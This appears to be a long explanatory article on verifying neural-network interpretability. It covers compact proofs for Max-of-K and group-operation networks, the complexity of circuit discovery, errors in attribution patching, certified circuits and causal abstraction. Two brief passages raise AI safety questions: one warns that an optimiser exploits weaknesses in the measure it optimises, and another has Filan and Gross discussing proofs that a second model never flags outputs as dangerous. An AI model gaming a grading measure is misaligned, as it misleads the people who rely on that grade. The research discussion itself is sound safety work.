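The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking these triples. Larger tokens get much more attention, so tokens well below the maximum have little influence. For each pair of largest and last token, the program looks up a gap, usually between 1 and 5, and treats every token at least that far below the maximum as if it were the most harmful such token. Sequences with another token inside the gap count as errors. For the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, these were about 6.9% of all sequences. Finding good gaps can take longer than trying every input, but the proof only has to contain the finished table.

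The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, related terms bounded separately | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, direct path approximated, error bounded row by row | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 |
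| Sub-cubic, direct path approximated, error bounded by its largest singular value | $2^{21}$ | 0.0000034 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes only 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is another 25 points lower.

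The drop from 0.702 to 0.349 comes from ignoring what two quantities have in common. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss by moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking any minimum, so they only have to bound small deviations from the average separately.

In the last row of the table, the program replaces the direct path with a rank-one approximation and bounds the remainder by a single number, the most it can stretch any vector. The resulting accuracy bound is valid but vacuous, since it certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Bounding how much the entries within each row can differ takes about as many operations and brings the accuracy bound back to 0.633.

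Testing a few thousand random inputs would give a tighter estimate of average accuracy than any of the shorter proofs. But a program of this kind counts a group of sequences only after proving that the network is right on every member. The 95.3% therefore combines worst-case guarantees for identifiable groups, which hold even if an adversary chooses the inputs from those groups. Gross and colleagues can also bound the accuracy under any other distribution over the same inputs by weighting the groups differently.

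The advantage of compact proofs over exhaustive checking grows with input length. Gross and colleagues trained 604 further networks on longer sequences or larger vocabularies. For sequences of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof gave an average accuracy bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. For sequences of five and ten numbers, the average bounds were 94.1% and 91.4%.

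### Unexplained noise

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, a form of patching that replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which replaces the unexplained parts with the values that do the most harm. A proof therefore rules out a bypass, because the unexplained parts can't change the certified answers, whatever they contain.

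However, the worst-case bound on small leftover terms grows quickly when several components act in sequence. Suppose every entry of some 100-by-100 matrices is 0.1 or −0.1, with the sign chosen at random. Each entry in the product of two such matrices is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.01. The signs mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about 0.1, but a bound based only on the sizes must allow for a sum of 1. Each further matrix multiplies this bound by ten, to 10 for three matrices and 100 for four, while the typical entry stays at about 0.1.

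The attention scores in the Max-of-K network are a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each, which left four remainders that look like noise. They asked how much the product of these remainders could change the score of one token relative to another. For comparison, one step in token size changes this raw score by about 7.

| How they bounded the product of the remainders | Largest difference | Equivalent in token steps |
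|---|---|---|
| Multiplying everything out (the true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, with part of the product multiplied out | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, with nothing multiplied out | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms (overall sizes) | 2,732 | 390 |

The true noise is too small to make the network prefer a token to the one just above it. The bound that takes the least compute allows for an error of 390 steps in a vocabulary of only 64 tokens. Even the bound of 97 steps substantially lowers the accuracy that can be proved. Proofs that partly multiply out the matrices for the attention scores establish an average accuracy bound of 0.675, and those that multiply nothing out establish 0.316.

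Multiplying four matrices would be practical even in a large model, as Gross acknowledged to Filan, but real networks have nonlinear steps between the matrices. The only obvious equivalent of multiplying out is then to run the network on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors fail to build up, because it depends on a very large number of coincidences. Gross sees two ways around this. One is to retrain networks so that the noise disappears or becomes systematic. The other is to replace the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case, which gives up the proof.

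### Modular addition and group operations

The Max-of-K network has no MLP, and MLPs contain most of the nonlinear steps in ordinary transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons, trained to compute $a + b$ modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent each number as an angle on a circle, and that the MLP in this design doubles an angle. They had checked the doubling by running all the inputs through the MLP, without explaining how the MLP does this.

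Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron has an angle $\phi$ on its input side and almost exactly $2\phi$ on its output side, and that the angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. The sum over neurons is then close to an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a numerical approximation of the integral. A program can bound the error by adding up how far each rectangle can differ from the curve. This takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible values, without checking every pair of inputs.

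The resulting bound on the MLP's error is non-vacuous, which Yip and colleagues define as a relative error below 100%. Gross, a co-author, told Filan that the bounds are not very tight. The explanation covers what each neuron does but not why the network is as accurate as it is. Some rectangles overshoot the curve and others undershoot it, and nobody can yet explain why these deviations cancel as well as they do.

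Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to judge between explanations of how a network works. Their networks receive two permutations of five objects and must output the permutation that results from applying one after the other. The 120 permutations form 14,400 pairs. Two earlier studies had reached different conclusions about which algorithm such networks use. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the permutations only rearrange, a structure both studies had missed.

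Their program takes the network and an explanation, and constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It computes the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the others, then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. Where the margin is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network must be right. The idealised network's symmetry makes the margin the same for every pair, so computing it takes little work. A false explanation weakens the resulting bound but can't produce a false guarantee, because the program measures the discrepancy between the two networks.

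Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, about three times faster than by trying every pair. The speedup is modest because comparing the real network with the ideal one takes most of the time. They could not get any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, a weak bound could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the noise is too large for the proof.

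### Crosscoder features

In all three studies, people had to devise the proof by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build such a proof automatically for a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. Researchers often find that individual features correspond to recognisable concepts. A crosscoder does the same for many layers at once with a single set of features, so it provides a possible description of the whole computation.

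The proof would establish that the model has a low loss on a given dataset. It would first compute the loss as if the crosscoder's description were perfect, then bound the error of that description layer by layer:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the error bound after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference, and $t_l$ is the new error the layer adds. If every $K_l$ were 2, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to about 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors. Errors compound in the same way in the Max-of-K proofs, though the network there is shallower.

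Part of $t_l$ arises because features interact. A ReLU's response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each, and checking every combination would take exponential time. The paper's simplest version keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error. In ordinary crosscoders for a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplies about 30% of the total feature contribution at a neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on the other features' contributions. At one setting, the strongest feature's share rose to 80%, and the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of what the full crosscoder achieved there, compared with 10% without the penalty.

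The bounds are still vacuous for the whole model, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* states, and are non-vacuous only within single MLP layers. Even a tight bound would cover only the chosen dataset, which is much narrower than the full input space of Max-of-K. For now, the useful result is the interaction measure, which indicates where a crosscoder's description of the model is incomplete.

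### When AI systems write the proofs

In 2025 Gross told Filan that leading AI models already seemed "basically good enough" to write machine-checked proofs about software, at least when they had similar examples to follow. Such proofs tend to be long and tedious rather than deep, and automation greatly reduces the effort of writing them.

The argument that $C$ never returns more than the true accuracy is the part of a compact proof that resembles such work. Gross and colleagues wrote theirs on paper. An AI system could translate it into a language like Lean, which would make mistakes much less likely to survive. But the bound and the number of operations depend on $C$ and the weights, so with a fully formal argument the sub-cubic proof would still take $2^{21}$ operations and prove an accuracy of at least 70.2%.

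To shorten or tighten the proof, an AI system would have to find a better $C$. Time spent searching doesn't count towards the length of the proof, so heavy use of AI is no disadvantage. There is room for improvement. For example, Gross and colleagues sketched a method for recovering some of the sequences that fall inside the gap, but did not implement it. The step from no useful bound to 95% for permutation networks suggests that better explanations could help more.

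Searching for better proofs also can't remove some limits. A program that certifies arbitrary weights has to read them, so its length can't fall much below the size of the network. If the noise stays small only by coincidence, there may be no short proof to find. The crosscoder work is the closest to a test so far because it automates the explanation, but its bounds for a whole model were vacuous. This suggests that the labour of writing proofs was not the main obstacle, though the work did not use AI systems to search for better proofs and so doesn't settle how much they could gain.

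Checking proofs can also be a bottleneck. Gross told Filan that the running time of proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs, often grows much faster than the size of the code being verified. He once estimated that one check would take more than 4,000 millennia, though he blames the slowness mostly on poor engineering. For high-stakes systems, he would rather have an AI write ordinary code for the task and prove things about that code. He also suggests having an AI write a simpler program that follows the same principles as a network. A proof about that program could be short and tight, but it would apply to the program, not the original network.

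### Proofs as a grade for explanations

Gross set out to prove things about networks, and came to value proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations. Useless explanations can easily score well on other measures. If a measure checks only whether the named parts of a network reproduce its behaviour, "the whole network" gets full marks. If it rewards short descriptions of the behaviour, "it computes the maximum" scores very well for a Max-of-K network without explaining how the network does it. Neither explanation makes a proof any shorter, so grading by proof length rewards neither. A measure that gives such explanations no credit would be especially valuable for grading explanations that AI systems generate in bulk, because an optimiser will exploit any weakness in the measure it optimises.

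There is some evidence that the grade reflects how well a proof's approximations fit the network. Among the 151 Max-of-K networks, those whose attention table was closer to rank one got tighter bounds from proofs that rely on that approximation. In one class of proofs, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in how tight the bounds were. However, the grade should only be compared between proofs of similar length. Across all the strategies, Gross and colleagues found that proofs based on more understanding of the network had looser bounds, because they used that understanding to discard more detail.

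An obvious objection is that proofs demand too much. Gross concedes that, by this standard, the explanations researchers now produce for large models are "horrible". He compares the demand to explaining how a person grows, which would require describing the growth processes and also establishing that no molecule anywhere in the body acts like a poison. A researcher may have the mechanism exactly right and still fail at the second task. That failure hardly matters to someone who wants to learn how a network can do arithmetic at all, but it leaves someone who needs to know that the network will never do a particular thing without that guarantee.

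The Max-of-K results support a further objection, that the grade depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof as well as on the explanation. With the same approximation of the direct path, one way of bounding the error gave 0.633 and another gave 0.0000034. Gross could answer that knowing which bound will work is itself a form of understanding. This is partly true, since the better methods exploit the fact that some components hardly vary. A good grade is still strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad one may result from either a poor explanation or a poor choice of bound.

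Filan asked Gross whether such proofs would address the hard problems of AI safety, since a bound on average performance does little to rule out a rare catastrophe or answers that only look good. Gross replied that one could widen the distribution and prove that a second model never flags the outputs as dangerous. The second model need not be fully trustworthy, because a sufficiently compact proof would show people why the outputs pass. This made Filan pessimistic, because he thought a compact proof that revealed so much must be very hard to get. Gross agreed that it would be hard. He does not expect proofs about today's large models as they stand, beyond running them on every input and merging a few nearly identical cases. But he sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to change the model until a proof becomes possible.

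## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Gross and colleagues had to work out by hand which parts of their network did the task before they could prove anything about it. Circuit discovery aims to automate that step. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and a program searches for the smallest part of the network that reproduces it. An exact search is feasible only for tiny networks. On larger ones, programs patch one connection at a time or use gradients to estimate the effect of patching, and neither method proves that the circuit matches the network. Verifiers can prove such a match for small image classifiers, but only over a small region of inputs.

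### The smallest faithful circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define the problem exactly for MLPs. Let $M$ be the network and $C$ a circuit, here a set of neurons that can still turn an input into an output after the program removes all the others. Given an input $x$ and a size limit $u$, the task is to find a circuit with

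$$|C| \le u \quad \text{and} \quad C(x) = M(x)$$

or to report that none exists. This is the local version, which concerns known inputs. In the global version, $C(x) = M(x)$ has to hold for every possible input.

The local version is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run on $x$, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. However, the problem translates efficiently into the satisfiability of logical formulas, for which good solvers exist. The global version is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that theorists believe is harder than NP, because checking even one proposed circuit means showing that it agrees with the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that match a network on test data can fail on other inputs.

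The problem remains hard even if we accept a slightly larger circuit. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one, and no family of fast algorithms can come arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms. These assumptions also rule out fast algorithms that succeed only with high probability, or on all but a few problems. The same results hold for finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and the smallest set that produces a chosen output when patched.

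Keeping the network shallow doesn't help either. The problem is W[1]-hard with respect to depth and several other measures of size, so there is probably no algorithm whose running time grows faster than polynomially only in those measures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no such algorithm exists, but since OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, the nonexistence of such an algorithm has been a separate assumption.

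Adolfi and colleagues also found a weaker goal that is tractable. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal makes the output wrong. To find one, a program can choose any order in which to remove the neurons. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at least one removal must change the output from right to wrong. Binary search finds such a removal in about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, but most of them may be unnecessary.

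These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, since existing methods often return unfaithful circuits. Those failures are evidence against the current methods, but they don't rule out a better one.

### Testing every edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated what researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the network as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges carry one node's output to another. It needs prompts that show the behaviour and corrupted versions that don't. Starting at the output and working back towards the input, it does the following for each edge:

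1. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
2. It runs the network and measures how much further the predictions have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.

One test case was GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", it predicts a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the network's 32,000 edges for this behaviour, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

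ACDC's result depends heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues also tried it on two small transformers whose weights were compiled from a known program, so they knew the correct circuit. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs, but it recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros. It also tends to miss heads that work against the behaviour. If the measure is the score of the right answer, removing a head that lowers that score looks like an improvement, even though the network uses the head to compute its answer. In one experiment, the order in which ACDC tested the edges changed the result.

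ACDC needs at least one run of the network per edge, and finer-grained searches need far more. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with one calculation. Suppose a component has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a + \delta$ on the corrupted one. Let $L$ be the score of interest as a function of this activation, with everything else about the prompt fixed. Patching measures the true effect, $\Delta = L(a+\delta) - L(a)$. If $L$ is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

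$$\Delta = \nabla L(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + R$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $R$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of $\delta$. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Two forward passes record the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass computes the gradient for every component at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this estimate to edges. Averaged over their tasks, it recovered known circuits better than ACDC did.

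The estimate can be badly wrong when a unit is saturated. Suppose a unit outputs $\min(a, 1)$ and the score equals that output. On the original prompt $a = 3$, and on the corrupted one $a = 0$. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the output is flat around $a = 3$, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is $0 \times (-3) = 0$. Attribution patching therefore ranks the unit as irrelevant, even though it determines the whole score.

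Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along the path from $a$ to $a + \delta$. In the example, the gradient is 0 between 3 and 1, and 1 between 1 and 0. The average is 1/3, so the estimate is $1/3 \times (-3) = -1$, which is exact. A program can only sample the path, and with ten evenly spaced points the estimate is −0.9. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to the edge method to make its circuits more faithful.

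Saturation also occurs in attention. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes in its relevance scores have almost no effect, though a large change can redirect its attention completely. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys, the activations a head uses to compute relevance scores. Their improved method computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

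Components can also be missed when their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The improved method therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer on an indirect path disrupts the cancellation.

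Kramár and colleagues recommend using these estimates as a filter and then patching the top-ranked components exactly, which exposes any that were ranked too high. To look for components ranked too low, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and derive a statistical bound on how large an effect they could still have missed. This bound is the closest any of these gradient methods comes to a guarantee, but it applies only to the prompts they tested.

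### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with exact patching on models of up to 9 billion parameters. It also tested a correction that adds the second-order term, either once or in five smaller steps along the path. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model reads a sentence about John and Mary that breaks off where Mary is handing something to somebody, and should continue with "John".

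| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five correction steps | Integrated gradients (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction works well on names in most models, but on factual recall, even five steps left errors of 32% to 64% across the five models tested. On Pythia-410M, a single step doubled the error because patching changed the activations too much for a second-order approximation. Neither one step nor a smooth formula would help with the saturated unit above, because its second derivative at $a = 3$ is also 0.

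Accurate estimates can take a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients with ten points, computed separately for each head, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. A single correction step took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. To reduce this further, they compute a reliability score, the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate, and correct only the components where it is high. On GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the compute.

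Such errors can change which components are included in a circuit. One head in GPT-2's fifth layer, known to detect repeated names, ranked seventh in importance by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also prove a bound on the remaining error. The bound depends on how fast the second derivatives change along the path, which they estimate from three points. With this estimate, the bound held in 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The theorem is correct, but because the rate of change is only estimated, the bound isn't guaranteed for any particular component.

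*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few components exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest. The method relies on two patterns in the errors. A few components account for most of the error, and a component's error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task.

Errors in whole circuits are easiest to measure when the correct circuit is known. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain known circuits. On 17 tasks, edge attribution patching got 3.6 edges wrong on average and took 34 seconds. With integrated gradients, it got 3.0 wrong in 49 seconds. Yin and colleagues' own method, which fits a sparse linear regression to recorded activations without patching, got 3.2 wrong in 16 seconds.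 Between 72% and 81% of each method's errors were missed edges, which are the worse kind for safety work because a missed edge could carry the computation that matters.

The choice of prompts affects the circuit as well. To limit this effect, *Certified Circuits* runs any discovery method many times on random subsets of the examples and keeps only components that appear in nearly every run. If each run drops each example with probability $p$, and a component must appear with a probability above $\tau$, its place in the circuit is safe against

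$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, that is five edits. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence, since the program estimates the probabilities from a limited number of runs. On image classifiers and GPT-2, the resulting circuits were also smaller and often more accurate, probably because components picked up from a few unusual examples drop out.

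### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Hadad and colleagues replace the test on sampled inputs with a proof. Their algorithm also starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, but it removes a component only if the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network throughout a region of inputs.

For input robustness, the program fixes the activations outside the circuit at constant values $\alpha$, such as zero, and lets the input vary. With $f_G$ for the full network, $f_C$ for the circuit and $Z$ for the region, the requirement is

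$$\|f_C(z \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Patching robustness keeps the circuit's input fixed at a reference $x$ and varies the other activations over all the values $h(z)$ that the full network produces in the region:

$$\|f_C(x \mid \text{rest} = h(z)) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Hadad and colleagues check either requirement by joining the circuit and the full network into a single network, which they give to the verifier. For patching robustness, the circuit and the full network receive separate inputs, and connections carry the full network's activations into the places that the circuit leaves out.

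The experiments used small image classifiers from the verification literature. The circuits' components were neurons in the handwritten-digit classifiers and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, in the classifiers for other datasets. The table compares circuits certified for input robustness with circuits found by testing sampled inputs. Sizes and times are averages over 100 batches of images, with one circuit per batch.

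| Dataset | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits that held in the whole region | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST, digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet, runway images | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the certified circuits passed, as they must if the verifier is sound. The sampled circuits took less than half a second each, but on every dataset more than half of them failed. The certified circuits were only 2% to 26% larger, so the sampled ones were mostly missing a few components that matter on inputs outside the sample.

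The results for patching robustness were similar. Of the circuits found by setting the other activations to zero or to their averages, 33% to 63% held when those activations could take any value the region allows. The certified circuits were about the same size and took 3 to 90 minutes each. Every attempted removal requires a new proof, so this method only works on networks that verifiers can already handle.

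### Four kinds of minimality

A certified circuit is faithful within its region, but it may still contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit and illustrate them with a network of two input bits and six nodes. The output combines the nodes with XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

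Equal terms cancel, so the network computes $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of its nodes is $x_2$ on all four inputs.

- **Quasi-minimal:** removing at least one of the nodes breaks the circuit. The whole network qualifies, because removing $v_1$ breaks it, even though $v_6$ does nothing.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single node breaks it. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ qualifies, although removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together would leave it faithful.
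- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of nodes breaks it. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ qualifies, since $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$ and neither node is enough alone.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer nodes. Only $\{v_1\}$ qualifies.

A program that removes one node at a time can do very badly here. If it removes $v_6$ first, removing any one of the other five nodes changes the output, so it stops and returns all five, even though one node would be enough.

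Adding a node can break a faithful circuit, as when $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ isn't. Monotonicity is the property that adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. If it held, a single pass of one-at-a-time removal would always end at a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds if the test requires both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region is one the network could produce from some input in that region. The condition on mixtures is hard to meet because each layer's activations depend on those of the layer before.

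Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. A group of components is a blocking set if removing all of them makes the circuit unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must therefore contain at least one member of each blocking set. If three blocking sets have no members in common, for example, a faithful circuit needs at least three components. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components and used a solver to find the smallest set that includes a member of each. In some runs, one-at-a-time removal produced a circuit of exactly that size, which proved that no faithful circuit could be smaller.

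### Attention heads in pretrained language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies the behaviour of an attention head in a language model, which is narrower than certifying a circuit. It checks whether the head keeps behaving the same way when the numbers that represent each token in the prompt all change by up to $\epsilon$. The behaviour might be that the head attends most to a particular token, gives a group of tokens at least a certain share of its attention, or keeps its attention about equally concentrated.

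Linear bounds are loose for attention because relevance scores are products of two varying quantities. Zhang and colleagues keep these products as exact quadratic formulas where they can. They also use the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose the bounds place the weights of three tokens in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But since the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3. The first token therefore always gets the most attention.

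Earlier studies of unperturbed prompts had identified two first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small, 0.1 and 0.10, as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts with a repeated name. At $\epsilon = 0.0005$, they could certify the most-attended token of head 0.10 on all 60 prompts, but could do so for head 0.1 on only one prompt. At 0.001, certification still succeeded for head 0.10 on 95% of the prompts, and at 0.002 it failed for both heads on every prompt.

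These radii are so small that none of these certificates covers a prompt with even one word changed. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is between 3% and 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For a smaller model, BERT-tiny, they also built a region around five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to the changes that matter in practice.

The certificates also weaken with depth. In GPT-2's first layer, Zhang and colleagues certified 70.2% of attention patterns as stable at $\epsilon = 0.001$, and attacks showed that at most 72.7% were stable. In the second layer, they certified 47.9%, and attacks put the maximum at 78.1%. In the second layer of GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% at $\epsilon = 0.0005$, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

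Only the first-layer results are fully proven. For deeper layers and the model's final output, part of the error bound is estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues looked for violations in 450 cases and found none. That is good evidence, but a safety factor chosen by experiment can't rule out an unsampled exception, so these results aren't strict guarantees. The method also has a fully proven fallback bound, but it is much looser.

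### Agreement without understanding

A certified circuit is guaranteed to differ from the network's output by at most $\delta$ on a given region of inputs, with a given treatment of the other components. This guarantee doesn't cover what the circuit's parts mean. In the XOR network, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ both match the full network on every input, and neither contains a superfluous node, so a verifier would accept both. But someone who found the first would conclude that the network copies $x_2$, while someone who found the second would conclude that it compares the two bits and then combines the result with $x_1$.

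A component can also be stable because it does little, so stability doesn't establish importance. Zhang and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with two heads per layer to find a repeated token. One head had the stronger certificates because its attention hardly moved under perturbation, but removing it left accuracy under attack at 100%. Removing the other head, whose attention followed the input, lowered that accuracy to 90% at the larger radii. To test an interpretation, a researcher has to write down the algorithm the circuit supposedly carries out and check whether the activations change as that algorithm requires.

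## Testing whether a network implements a given algorithm

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to implement a particular algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables must match a part of the network, and replacing a variable's value with its value from another input must change the algorithm's output in the same way that the matching replacement changes the network's output. For a finite set of inputs and one proposed matching, a program could check this by trying every swap. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and use gradient descent to find the matching. Sampling leaves some swaps untested, so the guarantee is only statistical. Searching for the matching creates a harder problem, because almost any network can pass if the matching is flexible enough.

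### One swap

Suppose a network adds three digits correctly, and somebody proposes that it does so through an intermediate sum:

$$s = a + b, \qquad y = s + c$$

The proposal must also specify where the network holds $s$, for example in four particular neurons. Suppose the base input for the test is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 9). In the algorithm, $s$ is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so replacing the base's $s$ with the source's and adding the base's third number gives $9 + 3 = 12$. In the network, a program records the values of the four neurons on the source input, writes them into the run on the base input, and finishes the run. The network passes if it outputs 12. This swap is a form of patching called an interchange intervention.

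The swap can distinguish between ways of adding, which ordinary testing can't do because every correct adder outputs 6 for the base input. If the four neurons hold $b + c$, the network outputs $1 + 14 = 15$ after the swap. If they hold only $a$, it outputs $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory, which also covers circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

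### How many swaps an exact check needs

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the algorithm has $k$ intermediate variables and each takes its value from a source input of its own, the number of swaps for a set $X$ of inputs is

$$|X|^{k+1}$$

Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, so testing the adder's one variable on every pair of inputs takes a million swaps. A second variable would raise that to a billion. With numbers up to 99 instead of digits, there are a million inputs, and even one variable takes a trillion swaps. Testing only one source for each of the 19 possible values of $a + b$ would not be enough without a proof about the weights, because the network's activations may differ between 4 + 5 and 3 + 6, and that difference may matter.

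A complete check gives a worst-case guarantee for one matching, on the listed inputs and swaps. Finding the right matching takes more work because there can be so many candidates. With two variables and a layer of 16 neurons, each neuron could belong to the first variable, the second or neither, which gives $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, possible matchings.

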